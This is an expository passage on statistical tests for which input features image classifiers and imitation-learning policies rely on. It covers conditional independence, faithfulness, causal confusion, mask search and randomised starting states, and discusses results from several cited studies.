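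Fixing the label can also hide which features a network uses. A network that brakes exactly when it should gives the same yes-or-no output for every image with a given label, so it would appear to use no features. Testing the network's numerical score is better because the score still varies within a class.

### A network with a known answer

Reimers and colleagues first tried the method on a network small enough to inspect directly. Each image showed a box or a cross, with a little random noise added to every pixel. Seven 3 × 2 pixel patterns appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to separate the classes. The network slid a single 3 × 2 grid of weights, called a kernel, over the image, and its output depended only on the best match. After training on 10,000 images, it classified every test image correctly, and the kernel's weights showed which pattern it had learned.

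Reimers and colleagues computed how well each pattern matched each image and compared this with the output. The squared correlation was 1.000 for the learned pattern and between 0.978 and 0.985 for the other six, so all seven would have seemed relevant from correlation alone. Partial correlation, controlling for the label, gave a p-value of 0.000 for the learned pattern and between 0.384 and 0.980 for the others. At a threshold of 0.05, this test classified all seven patterns correctly.

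The images suited the method because only the noise varies within a class, and that noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Once the label is known, different patterns are therefore nearly independent of each other.

### Photographs, sparrows and skin lesions

Reimers and colleagues tested two classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, that list the objects in real photographs of everyday scenes from the MS COCO collection. For each of 80 kinds of object, they tested whether the classifier's score depended on the object's size or position in images that contained it. They used a fast approximation of the kernel conditional test and a threshold of 0.001. The table shows for how many kinds of object they found a dependence.

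| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Left or right half of the image | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half of the image | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

At that threshold, chance alone would produce about 0.08 positives per row, so most of these dependences are real. The low numbers for left and right make sense, at least for ML-GCN, because its training flipped images horizontally at random. But part of the 51 for vertical position may be due to area, because things low in a photograph tend to be close to the camera and so look large. This is the same problem as with height and volume.

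The negative results are harder to interpret. Area appeared irrelevant for seven kinds of object, including toasters and hairdryers. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network recognises these two by their surroundings. But each appears in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267, so the test may have had too little data.

They then tested whether a bird classifier tells white-throated from white-crowned sparrows as an ornithologist would, by the yellow patches near the eyes and the white throat. The p-values for the area and colour of these markings ranged from 0.330 to 0.446, and Reimers and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't use them. This doesn't follow, because the test used only 120 images and compared birds of the same species. That comparison removes the main difference between the species, which is whether a bird has the markings. A network that detected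 a yellow patch but ignored its size and exact shade would give the same result.

The last test used the HAM10000 collection of skin images and a classifier for two conditions, melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The feature tested was the number of axes along which the lesion's outline is symmetric. The score for seborrhoeic keratosis depended on it (p = 0.022), but the score for melanoma did not (p = 0.632). Dermatologists use symmetry to recognise melanoma, so one would have expected the opposite.

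### Later studies from Jena

The group at the University of Jena then found the opposite. According to Reimers, they trained new skin classifiers, some with the same recipe as the one tested in 2020, and this time symmetry mattered for melanoma but not for seborrhoeic keratosis. So did the sharpness of the lesion's border. Both results could be correct because the networks differ, but the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on one p-value of 0.022.

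The new classifiers' outputs also depended strongly on the patient's age and on coloured patches in the image. As a control, the tests included features that should contain almost no information about the lesion, and found no sign that the classifiers used any of them.

A similar control failed in the melanoma experiment of Penzel and colleagues. They trained two networks, one from random weights and one from weights learned on ordinary photographs, and tested twelve features during training. Both networks appeared to use the image's ID number in the archive. Changing that number could not change the output, because it is not in the picture. But the numbers are consecutive, so they indicate which collection an image came from, and collections differ in ways that a network can detect.

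To limit false positives, Penzel and colleagues count a feature as used only if at least two of three tests reject independence at a threshold of 0.01. On a handwritten-digit task, the nearest-neighbour test flagged nearly all of 20 features throughout training, while the two kernel tests flagged fewer. Voting protects against the weaknesses of a single test, but not against a missing confounder, which distorts the results of all three.

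Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, tested two models that predict from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. The outputs of both depended on the diameter of the head, which farmers also use to judge readiness. But leaves hide the head from the drone, so a bigger head under the same leaves would give the same image and the same output. The models must therefore respond to something visible that correlates with head size. The dependence on diameter is good enough evidence that the models have learned something relevant to the task, but it does not predict what happens when only the head grows.

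Only one study in the series also checks its results by intervention. In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) asked whether 17 classifiers of facial expressions use the symmetry of the face. They photographed 36 healthy people and 36 patients with paralysis on one side of the face, all imitating set expressions. One group of classifiers recognised the healthy people's expressions 97.40% of the time and the patients' 58.25% of the time. Büchner and colleagues tested each classifier's "happy" score using two measures of symmetry, and 33 of the 34 tests were significant at 0.01.

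These tests alone do not rule out other explanations. For instance, the patients and the healthy people were recorded with different cameras, and the conditioning set did not include the camera. Büchner and colleagues therefore rendered 200 artificial faces and reduced the movement of the left half step by step, keeping identity, lighting and pose the same. On average, every classifier gave lower scores to less symmetric faces, for all six expressions. The largest effect was 3.7 percentage points per step, for one model's "surprise" score, and the smallest was 0.02. The rendered faces do not look quite like photographs, but differences between cameras cannot explain this result. The experiment also shows the direction and size of the effect, which the first 34 tests did not.

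### What changes for a policy

All these networks classify each image separately, and their output does not affect which image comes next. But a policy's actions help determine its next input, and a policy also has no ground truth in the sense that the argument requires.

The correct label for a photograph, such as "dog", names the thing that caused the image's features. The closest equivalent for a driving network is the expert's action, but here the features of the road scene cause the action. Conditioning on the expert's action therefore means conditioning on a collider, a common effect of those features. Suppose pedestrians and red lights are each present 20% of the time, independently of each other. The expert brakes for either, and the network brakes only for pedestrians. Among the steps in which the expert brakes, the network brakes in 20% of those with a red light and in all of those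 without one, because without a red light the expert must have braked for a pedestrian. A test will find this dependence, and the investigator will wrongly conclude that red lights affect the network.

Timing can also undermine premise 2. In de Haan and colleagues' example, the dashboard light comes on immediately when the driver brakes. If the recorder saves each camera frame slightly after the brake reading it is paired with, the light in the frame is an effect of that braking. The light and the braking will then remain dependent even when the road scene is held fixed, so the light will look like a cause of the braking.

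With the clocks aligned, the common causes of a feature and an action lie in the past, and there are two natural ways to control for them. De Haan and colleagues condition on the previous observation and action, which in their causal graph are the only things that connect the current features with one another. The alternative is to condition on all the other current features. If the policy is a network without memory and the features together capture everything in its input, this rules out confounding, because nothing else can affect the output. If the network has memory, the investigator must also condition on the contents of that memory. With a human driver, the investigator can never be sure of having included everything that affects the action.

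The two choices can lead to different answers, as in the toy brake-light model. Here the copier runs on the expert's recordings and brakes when the light is on.

| Feature and driver | Affects the action? | Nothing held fixed | Previous step held fixed | Other current feature held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, expert | yes | dependent | dependent | dependent |
| Light, expert | no | dependent | independent | independent |
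| Pedestrian, copier | no | dependent | independent | independent |
| Light, copier | yes | dependent | independent | dependent |

When nothing is held fixed, every feature appears to be used. Holding the other current feature fixed gives the right answer in all four cases. Holding the previous step fixed gives the right answer in three. The one error is serious because the test misses the copier's use of the light, the only feature the copier responds to. The light always shows the previous braking, so once that is fixed, neither the light nor the copier's output can vary.

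Adding more variables can make the test misleading. The investigator should leave out anything that happens after the action, because it may be a collider. She should also leave out anything that lies between the feature and the action. For example, if she held fixed the network's internal estimate of whether a pedestrian is present, the pedestrian would appear to have no effect.

### The faithfulness assumption

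The copier's light shows why independence is weaker evidence than dependence. If the conditioning set is complete, inferring use from dependence relies only on the rule that d-separated variables are independent, which holds in every structural causal model with independent noise terms. Inferring non-use from independence relies on the converse, that independent variables are d-separated, which has to be assumed.

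A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if it contains no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies. That is, for any disjoint sets of variables X, Y and Z, if X and Y are independent given Z, then Z d-separates X and Y in the graph. No conditioning set can block a direct arrow from a feature to the action, so under faithfulness a feature that directly affects the action stays dependent on it whatever other variables we condition on. Finding the two independent given any one conditioning set therefore rules out the arrow, but only if faithfulness holds.

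Causal discovery algorithms, which try to recover a causal graph from recorded data, rely heavily on the faithfulness assumption. The best known, the PC algorithm, deletes the arrow between two variables as soon as it finds a conditioning set that makes them independent, so one misleading set can make it miss a real cause.

### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness can fail because a feature affects the action along two paths with opposite effects. Let

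O₂ = O₁ + N₂ and A = O₁ − O₂ + N,

where N₂ and N are independent noise. Raising O₁ by one raises the action by one directly and lowers it by one through O₂. Substituting the first equation into the second gives A = −N₂ + N, in which O₁ no longer appears. The policy uses O₁, but O₁ and A are independent, and a test of the two alone will never find the connection, however large the sample.

A sensible policy can easily behave this way. Let O₁ be the position of the car in front one frame ago and O₂ its position now. The difference O₂ − O₁ is how far the car has moved, and a driver who reacts to that movement needs both positions. If the movement is independent of where the car started, O₁ is independent of the action. The video-game policies of de Haan and colleagues also receive two consecutive frames, from which a network can compute the ball's direction.

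Holding O₂ fixed reveals the effect of O₁ on A. If O₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, the correlation between O₁ and A is zero, but their partial correlation given O₂ is 0.58. Similarly, for the policy that brakes when exactly one of two warning lights is on, holding one light fixed reveals the other's effect on braking. Reimers lists this as another case that violates the assumptions of his method.

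The investigator doesn't need to assume faithfulness if she conditions on every other input to the policy and every value of the feature sometimes occurs at every setting of those inputs. The second condition is called positivity, and the recordings from the two familiar mazes violated it. When both conditions hold, comparing records that differ only in the feature is as good as setting the feature herself. If the feature and the action are then independent given the other inputs, the feature has no effect on the distribution of actions.

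### Features fixed by the past

The copier's recordings lack positivity when the previous step is held fixed. De Haan and colleagues found the same failure in MountainCar, where the expert responds to the car's position and speed, and the expert's previous action is the nuisance feature. They estimated the mutual information, in bits, between each feature and the expert's action, first without conditioning and then given the previous observation and action.

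| Feature | Nothing held fixed | Previous step held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Nuisance feature | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the first column, the nuisance feature looks more important than one of the two causes. In the second, every value is close to zero, and an investigator would conclude that the expert uses none of the features. This is because the simulator computes the car's new position and speed exactly from the old ones and the last action, so once the previous step is known, the current features contain no further information about the expert's next move. The true values in the second column should all be zero, and the small values that remain are presumably estimation error. The largest of them belongs to the nuisance feature, so an investigator who picked the feature with the highest value would pick the wrong one.

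De Haan and colleagues point out that such features are common. The frame of the windscreen, for example, never changes. A robot's goal usually stays the same for a whole episode, so it adds no information once the previous step is known, and a test of this kind would wrongly suggest that the robot does not use its goal. Comparing episodes with different goals would avoid the error.

Their conclusion that only active interventions can determine the causal model goes further than the table supports, because the errors come partly from the conditioning set. At a given speed, the car can be in many positions, and the expert's choice depends on which. Once position and speed are both fixed, the previous action makes no difference to that choice. So a test that held the other current features fixed would, with unlimited data, get all three right. With real data this is less certain, because position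 and speed are continuous and the investigator can match them only approximately. Among roughly matched records, the previous action may still help to predict the next.

Some explanations of a policy's behaviour predict identical recordings, so no test on those recordings can distinguish between them, whatever conditioning set it uses. For example, a driver who brakes whenever the light is on and a driver who repeats their last action behave identically as long as the light works.

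### Are violations rare?

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact violations almost never happen. With general coefficients, the cancelling example becomes O₂ = cO₁ + N₂ and A = aO₁ + bO₂ + N, and the two effects of O₁ on A cancel only if a + bc = 0. The coefficients that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has zero volume in the three-dimensional space of possible coefficients. If a, b and c were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of cancellation would therefore be zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that violations have probability zero in this sense for linear models with Gaussian noise on any graph, and Meek proved the same for discrete variables in 1995.

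Uhler and colleagues replied in 2013 that near-violations cause almost as much trouble, because nobody can distinguish a tiny dependence from none in a finite sample, and the coefficients that produce near-violations fill a nonzero volume. If a, b and c are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the total effect a + bc lies within 0.1 of zero about 10% of the time. In those cases, if O₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, the correlation between O₁ and A is below 0.1 in magnitude, and a test with 100 trials at a threshold of 0.05 misses it more than 80% of the time. Larger graphs have more paths that can nearly cancel and more conditioning sets in which they can do so, and Uhler and colleagues showed that the share of coefficients close to some violation can become surprisingly large.

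Trained networks raise a related difficulty because nearly all their weights are nonzero, so almost every input has some slight effect. Penzel and colleagues trained a small network on 100 inputs, only two of which determined the correct answer. At the start of training, the tests flagged 26 inputs, though the network very probably responded to all 100, most of them too weakly to detect. After 45 rounds of training, the tests flagged only the two relevant inputs, but even then they can only have shown that the network hardly used the other 98, not that it ignored them.

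The defence also assumes that the coefficients are random, but training would push a network towards exactly the +1 and −1 of the driver who watches the car in front, because the difference between the two positions is what matters. Where one variable completely determines another, the coefficients are irrelevant. In MountainCar, for example, the next position follows exactly from the last step whatever the strength of gravity or the engine. The proofs require every variable to have some randomness of its own, which a deterministic simulator lacks. Faithfulness is therefore a poor default for behaviour recorded in simulators. It is more plausible on a real road, where wind, other drivers and imperfect sensors keep adding noise.

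### Which failures interventions repair

Setting a feature by coin toss rules out forgotten confounders and restores the variation that determinism removes. The copier brakes whenever the coin turns the light on, whatever happened at the previous step, while the driver who repeats their last action does not react to the light. Random equipment faults can have the same effect, so recordings from faulty equipment can be more useful than clean ones. Suppose the lamp should be lit in about 200 of 1,000 steps and fails at random in 1% of those 200, or about twice. If the copier brakes in 198 of the 200 steps and the two exceptions are exactly the two failures, the probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 19,900.

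When effects cancel, setting O₁ and letting O₂ follow measures only the total effect, which is still zero. To detect the direct effect of O₁, the investigator has to hold O₂ fixed or set it with a separate coin flip. In the driving example, this means moving the other car in one frame but not the other.

Interventions do not entirely remove the need to assume faithfulness. De Haan and colleagues prove that a faithful model must have the right causal graph if it correctly predicts the expert's response to every setting of the inputs. The example of the two warning lights shows why an investigator who examines features one at a time needs some such assumption. So does a case where either of two features is enough to produce the action.

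Randomising by coin toss is usually not an option with a human expert. Choosing how each episode begins restores some of the missing variation, but the conclusions then depend on another faithfulness assumption.

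## Finding the causal inputs by running masked policies

In MountainCar, the recordings could not show which inputs affected the expert's actions once the previous step was held fixed. De Haan and colleagues therefore train policies on different subsets of the features, run them, and keep the subset that works best. This should work because some nuisance features predict the expert's actions only while the expert is in control. The brake light, for example, stops being useful as soon as the copier drives, so a policy that relies on it should do badly.

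### More information, less reward

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input as a known nuisance feature in five tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They also trained an identical network on the same demonstrations without the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, they replaced it with random noise so that both networks had the same number of inputs.

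All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that received the previous action as input earned less reward when they ran. They either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations, so choosing by that error would have selected the worse player.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the driving results of *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Two networks learned to drive in the video game GTA V, and one of them also received a record of the car's past positions.

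| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower means better prediction) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The result is consistent with causal confusion, but nobody tested which features the network used. A network that uses the right parts of the history might also drive badly because its own mistakes produce histories unlike any in the training data.

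### One network for all the masks

MountainCar has three features here and therefore eight masks, few enough to train a separate network for each. With 30 latents this is impossible, so de Haan and colleagues train one network for all the masks:

action = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the list of features, and G is a mask that marks each feature as visible (1) or hidden (0). At each training step, G is set by a coin toss for each feature, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the visible features. Fixing G after training gives a policy π_G that uses only the features G leaves visible.

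### Two ways to score a mask

The simplest way to score a mask is to hold it fixed, run the policy for an episode and add up the reward. This intervenes on the rule that produces the actions, not on the features themselves.

If an expert is available to answer questions, the investigator can instead score masks by how well they match the answers. She runs policies with random masks, collects the states they reach, and asks the expert only about those where the policies disagree most. The measure of disagreement is

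D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X))]

where π_mix is the average of all the masked policies.

In the toy brake-light model, suppose each of the four masked policies predicts braking as well as its visible features allow. On an empty road with the light off, all four rarely brake, and D is 0.06 nats. When a pedestrian has just appeared and the light is still off, the two policies that see the pedestrian brake. The one that sees only the light brakes with probability 0.025, and the one that sees nothing brakes with probability 0.2. D is then 0.53 nats, its highest value across the four possible states, so the expert would be asked first about the state in which the copier is most dangerous.

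A reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper asked whether the wrong masks might all agree with one another. This is possible, and if the wrong masks far outnumber the right ones, D can be low in exactly the states where the expert's answer would matter.

### Searching with a regression

Scoring a billion masks is impossible, so de Haan and colleagues assume that each visible feature adds a fixed amount to the score, wᵢ for feature i. The search by reward then runs as follows:

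1. Set all the weights wᵢ to zero.
2. Draw a mask in which feature i is visible with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At first, this is ½ for every feature.
3. Run an episode with this mask and record the total reward.
4. Fit the weights again by linear regression on all the masks and rewards so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds, then keep every feature with a positive weight.

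The temperature τ controls how quickly the search settles on the masks that look best. The search that uses expert answers works the same way, except that the score comes from the prediction error on those answers. The published algorithm regresses on the error itself, which would favour the worst masks, so the error's sign has to be reversed.

Here is a small round for MountainCar with invented rewards. Each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode stops after 200 steps, so a total of −200 means the car never reached the goal.

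| Position | Speed | Previous action | Reward (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | hidden | −120 |
| visible | hidden | visible | −190 |
| hidden | visible | visible | −160 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | −200 |

Each feature is visible in two episodes and hidden in two, so its weight is the average reward when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. The weight is −155 − (−180) = 25 for position, 55 for speed and −15 for the previous action. The MountainCar code that de Haan and colleagues released uses ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero and here halves them to 12.5, 27.5 and −7.5. At the code's temperature of 10, the next mask shows position with probability 0.78, speed with probability 0.94 and the previous action with probability 0.32. If the search stopped here, it would keep position and speed.

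That is the right answer, but the evidence for it is weak. If the second episode had started from an easier position and scored −155, the weight of the previous action would have been slightly positive, and the search would have kept the previous action as an input. The code has no significance test, so a weight of 0.1 counts as much as a weight of 50.

### Results

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward found exactly the true causes within tens of episodes, and its policies performed almost as well as policies trained without the previous action. De Haan and colleagues could check the masks because they had added the previous action as a nuisance feature themselves. The Hopper result is more impressive because its 14 inputs allow 16,384 masks.

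They compared the method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's and the policy trains until the network can't tell them apart. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Adding the previous action to the policy's inputs made no significant difference to GAIL's performance, presumably because GAIL evaluates the policy on the policy's own runs, where reliance on a nuisance feature shows up as strange behaviour.

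Another comparison used the same random masks in training but gave the policy all inputs afterwards. This amounts to dropout, a standard way to stop a network relying too heavily on any one input. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but clearly less than choosing a mask did, so random masking alone does not explain the gain from choosing one.

For the Atari games, the features were β-VAE latents, 30 for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Using these latents reduced reward somewhat even without the previous action. Relative to that lower baseline, the search recovered all the reward lost to causal confusion on Pong and UpNDown and part of it on Enduro. Dropout helped only on UpNDown.

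Expert queries also identified the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper, though the resulting policies recovered only part of the lost reward. This approach took far fewer queries than DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert about the states its policy reaches and retrains on the answers. DAgger needed hundreds of queries for similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, expert queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. A game's outcome can depend on a few decisive moves, and a mask whose policy gets those wrong but matches the expert everywhere else would still score well on agreement.

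### Does the best mask show what the expert used?

The search by reward finds inputs that help a policy perform well, which may not be the ones the expert used. Suppose a driver slows down for puddles to keep the car clean, and the reward counts only speed and collisions. Hiding the puddles from the policy then raises the reward, so the search drops a feature that influenced the expert. The search can also keep an input the expert ignored. If the encoder blurs the pedestrian, a thermal sensor that the driver never looked at can get a positive weight because it supplies the missing information. Both results may suit an engineer who only wants a good policy, but they misidentify the inputs the expert used.

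Measuring agreement with the expert comes closer to answering that question, since a policy that ignores puddles would give wrong answers about them. But it can't show whether a feature is causal if the network has learned to ignore it. Showing or hiding such a feature doesn't change the answers, so its true weight is zero and whether the search keeps it depends on noise.

The linear score causes a separate problem when features interact. The four invented rewards above also fit an explanation in which the previous action has no effect. In that case, seeing the position raises the reward by 10 points when the speed is hidden (from −200 to −190) and by 40 when it is visible (from −160 to −120). The regression has no term for this interaction, so the effect appears in the previous action's coefficient instead. Running all eight masks equally often would distinguish the two explanations.

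With enough random masks, a linear score can detect even features that are useless alone. If the expert brakes when exactly one of two warning lights is on, a policy that sees both lights is always right, and any other policy is right half the time. When the second light is visible in half the masks, showing the first raises average accuracy from 50% to 75%, so the first light gets a clearly positive weight. But the search adjusts how often it shows each feature based on earlier scores. If a few unlucky scores cut the second light's chance of being visible to 10%, showing the first raises average accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

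Another reviewer pointed out that running a half-trained policy in the real world may be unsafe, and that an expert may find it hard to say what they would do in a situation presented without its context.

### Later remedies

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) avoids trial runs. Its method, OREO, first trains an encoder that assigns each region of an image one of 512 codes, so that similar objects tend to share a code. While the policy trains, OREO selects each code with probability ½ and hides every region that has a selected code. After training, the policy receives the whole image.

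On 27 Atari games with the previous action on the screen, OREO averaged 105.6% on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, compared with 73.2% for behaviour cloning and 71.7% for de Haan and colleagues' masked network. The medians are closer together, at 51.2%, 44.1% and 36.2% respectively, so large gains on some games account for much of OREO's lead. The comparison left out the search for a mask, but adding it reportedly improved the masked network only slightly. These results suggest that the success on three games may not carry over to others, perhaps because the latents were poorly separated. OREO makes the policy spread its reliance over more objects but, as its paper acknowledges, does not identify causes.

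*GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a human looked to guide the policy's training, and combining it with OREO works better than OREO alone. Gaze is evidence of what affects the expert's actions, though people also look at things that don't affect what they do.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, report that modern diffusion policies often depend too little on past actions rather than too much. They train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. They also train the image encoder on short histories and then freeze it. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) attributes some of the improvement to this step. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that freezing the encoder made performance substantially worse, so the effect probably depends on the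 network and the task.

Mark and colleagues blame a lack of coverage, since demonstrations contain only a few of the histories a robot can produce. In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code, which required counting its button presses. Training the encoder to predict that count made it more accurate on expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and task success from 56% to 19%. Knowing the right variable is therefore not enough if the network infers it from the wrong cues. To fix this, they show the policy only a few key frames, such as those when a button was pressed. This narrows the inputs, but the designers choose which events count, so the method does not discover which inputs the expert used.

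Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, go further and require a causal diagram from the start. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot crosses a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass affects nothing in the diagram, so their method hides it. Across their tasks, the policies averaged 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored the diagram almost always failed, which shows how much the right inputs help when they are already known.

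*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* still searches for the causal inputs by reward. It uses a robot policy called ACT, which learned to pass a red cube from one arm to the other beside six irrelevant cubes that never moved. With those six cubes removed, plain ACT succeeded 23% of the time and the version with a searched mask succeeded 82% of the time. A random mask gave 48%, so a good part of the gain came from masking and the rest from the search. Showing every feature gave only 2%. This is weak evidence about the features, because the network had never trained on anything like a full view. The encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, and random masks almost always show between 49% and 51% of them.

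The paper also argues that the features need not be disentangled. Its proof shows that the causes of an action determine a unique rule for that action even when the features influence one another. The proof does not show that a mask can separate a cause from a nuisance when one feature contains both, which was the problem in the rotated version of MountainCar.

Searching by reward can reveal a policy's reliance on the six cubes only if someone moves or removes them during the search. The previous action becomes misleading as soon as the policy runs, but cubes that never move stay as they were in training, and plain ACT succeeded 89% of the time with them in place.

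## Varying the starting state when the inputs cannot be changed

Scoring masks requires either a reward or an expert who answers questions, and searching by reward also requires running half-trained policies. Pfrommer and colleagues assume only that the investigator can choose the state in which each episode begins and then record what the expert does.

The state consists of the quantities, such as positions and speeds, that together with the action determine what happens next. The features are the latents that an encoder extracts from each image. The investigator sets the starting state and therefore knows it, but she cannot set the features directly.

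### The rule

Suppose the expert uses a feature O, so the causal graph has an arrow from O to the action A. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that an expert attends only to features that reflect the state, so some state variable S must have an arrow into O. Together, these arrows form the path

S → O → A

Under faithfulness, S is then dependent on both O and A. If no state variable is dependent on both, the expert does not use O, so the investigator can mask it.

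For the brake-light car, suppose one coin toss decides whether each drive starts with a pedestrian in front of the car, and another decides whether the tank is full. The brake light still shows the last braking before the drive, so it is on in, say, 20% of the starts whichever way the coins fall.

| Feature | State variable it depends on | Does braking depend on that variable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
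| View of the pedestrian | Pedestrian | yes | keep |
| Fuel gauge | Fuel level | no | mask |
| Brake light | none | – | mask |

The same rule could have masked the six idle cubes that misled the robot arm in the previous section, without any trial runs, if someone had moved the cubes before each demonstration. Their positions would then have affected the image but not the demonstrator's movements, at least if she didn't have to reach around them.

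All the tests are of unconditional independence. They don't need to condition on anything because the investigator sets the starting state at random, so it has no common cause with any other variable.

The rule also never compares a feature directly with the action, because nobody has randomised the feature and the comparison could be confounded. For example, low sun at some starts might make the lamp look lit and also make the driver brake. The lamp and the braking would then be dependent, but neither the sun nor the lamp would depend on the coin that placed the pedestrian.

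### Why later steps are no use

In the toy model, the expert brakes at step one exactly when a pedestrian is present, and the lamp is on at step two if the expert braked at step one. The pedestrian is usually still there at step two. The lamp is on in 97% of drives with a pedestrian at step two (0.45 / 0.4625) and in 9% of drives without one (0.05 / 0.5375). A test at step two would therefore find that the lamp depends on the pedestrian, and the rule would keep the lamp. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that by the second step, almost any two variables share a past cause.

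The first step has the same problem if the investigator starts recording in the middle of a drive. The lamp and the pedestrian are then linked, as in the original recordings, and she has to place the pedestrian herself to break the link.

In principle, she could use later steps by conditioning on the past. But holding the previous step fixed made every feature in MountainCar look irrelevant.

Using only the first step leaves most of the data out of the tests. A thousand demonstrations of 100 steps each contain 100,000 frames, but each test has only 1,000 rows because it uses one pair of values per demonstration. These rows come from separate episodes, though, so they do not have the dependence between neighbouring frames that invalidates a simple permutation test. The other frames are still useful for training the final policy.

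### The algorithm

Pfrommer and colleagues first train a β-VAE on recordings of a random policy. The rest of the method has five steps.

1. Draw N starting states from a distribution that covers every region of possible states, and record the expert from each one.
2. For each state variable and each feature, compute Hoeffding's D from their N pairs of values at the first step.
3. For each state variable and each component of the action, compute D between the variable's starting value and the action at each of the first H steps.
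4. Keep a feature if at least one state variable has a D above a small threshold γ both with the feature and with some action in those H steps. Mask every other feature.
5. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on images that the decoder redraws with the masked latents set to zero.

With four state variables, three features, one action component and H = 3, this takes 4 × 3 = 12 tests in step 2 and 4 × 3 = 12 in step 3. Each test on a thousand pairs takes milliseconds, so choosing the mask takes almost no time compared with training the policy.

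### What the method assumes

Besides faithfulness, Pfrommer and colleagues make four assumptions.

1. The causal graph is the same at every time step. This lets them apply a conclusion from the first step to the whole episode.
2. The expert attends only to features that reflect the underlying state.
3. An expert who reacts to a feature at all does so at least once within H steps, called the reaction horizon.
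4. If one fixes any set of variables by intervention and conditions on any others, the remaining variables still have a joint distribution with a bounded density, and this distribution changes continuously with the fixed values. This excludes variables that take only a few values.

The second assumption rules out an expert who relies on a display of their own last action. Relying on the last action is useful for some controllers, for example to avoid changing the force too abruptly. If such a controller read its last command from the screen, the rule would mask the display even though the controller used it.

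H can be as long as the whole episode, but a longer horizon makes the rule less selective. Suppose a lorry has a gauge that shows the weight of its load, and the driver never looks at it. The load does not affect the driver's first action, but it affects how much the lorry slows down, and the driver reacts to the new speed at the second step. The rule therefore masks the gauge when H = 1 but keeps it when H = 2. But a short horizon can miss a road sign that the driver acts on ten steps after seeing it.

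### What the theorems guarantee

Pfrommer and colleagues call their method conservative, meaning that it does not mask a feature the expert uses. For natural recordings, this follows from faithfulness. But changing how episodes start changes the distribution of the data, and the new distribution need not be faithful. In the extreme case, if every episode starts in the same state, that state is a constant. A constant is independent of everything, so every test finds no dependence and the algorithm masks every feature, including the pedestrian.

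By Theorem 1, a better choice of starting states avoids this. If the starting distribution has a nonzero density everywhere, the algorithm keeps every feature the expert uses, with probability one as the number of episodes grows. In the theorem, W is a random seed that stands for everything else that differs between episodes. It is uniformly distributed between two limits, and the result holds for almost every choice of those limits.

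The proof has to rule out effects that cancel across seeds. Suppose that at seed w, the driver brakes with probability ½ + w/2 on a wet road and ½ − w/2 on a dry one. Wetness changes the probability of braking by w, which is positive for some seeds and negative for others. If W ranges from −1 to b, the average effect is (b − 1)/2, which is zero only when b is 1.

The general argument is similar. If the effects cancel at some upper limit, moving that limit slightly adds or removes seeds close to it. Those seeds have a nonzero effect, so the average is no longer zero. The limits at which effects cancel are therefore isolated points, and a range picked at random will almost never end on one of them.

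The proof appears to have a gap here. It requires the state to have an effect at every seed, and a lemma is meant to derive this from faithfulness, but faithfulness implies only that the effect exists at some seeds. For example, let W be the temperature, and suppose the driver responds to a wet road only below freezing. Then in every range of temperatures above freezing, the wetness has no effect, and the algorithm masks it. The recordings must therefore include the conditions in which the expert uses the feature.

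By Theorem 2, given enough data, randomising the starting state never loses a correct mask that natural starts would give. If a state variable and a feature are independent in the natural recordings, faithfulness implies that the graph has no open path between them. Randomising the starting state only removes arrows, and removing arrows cannot open a path.

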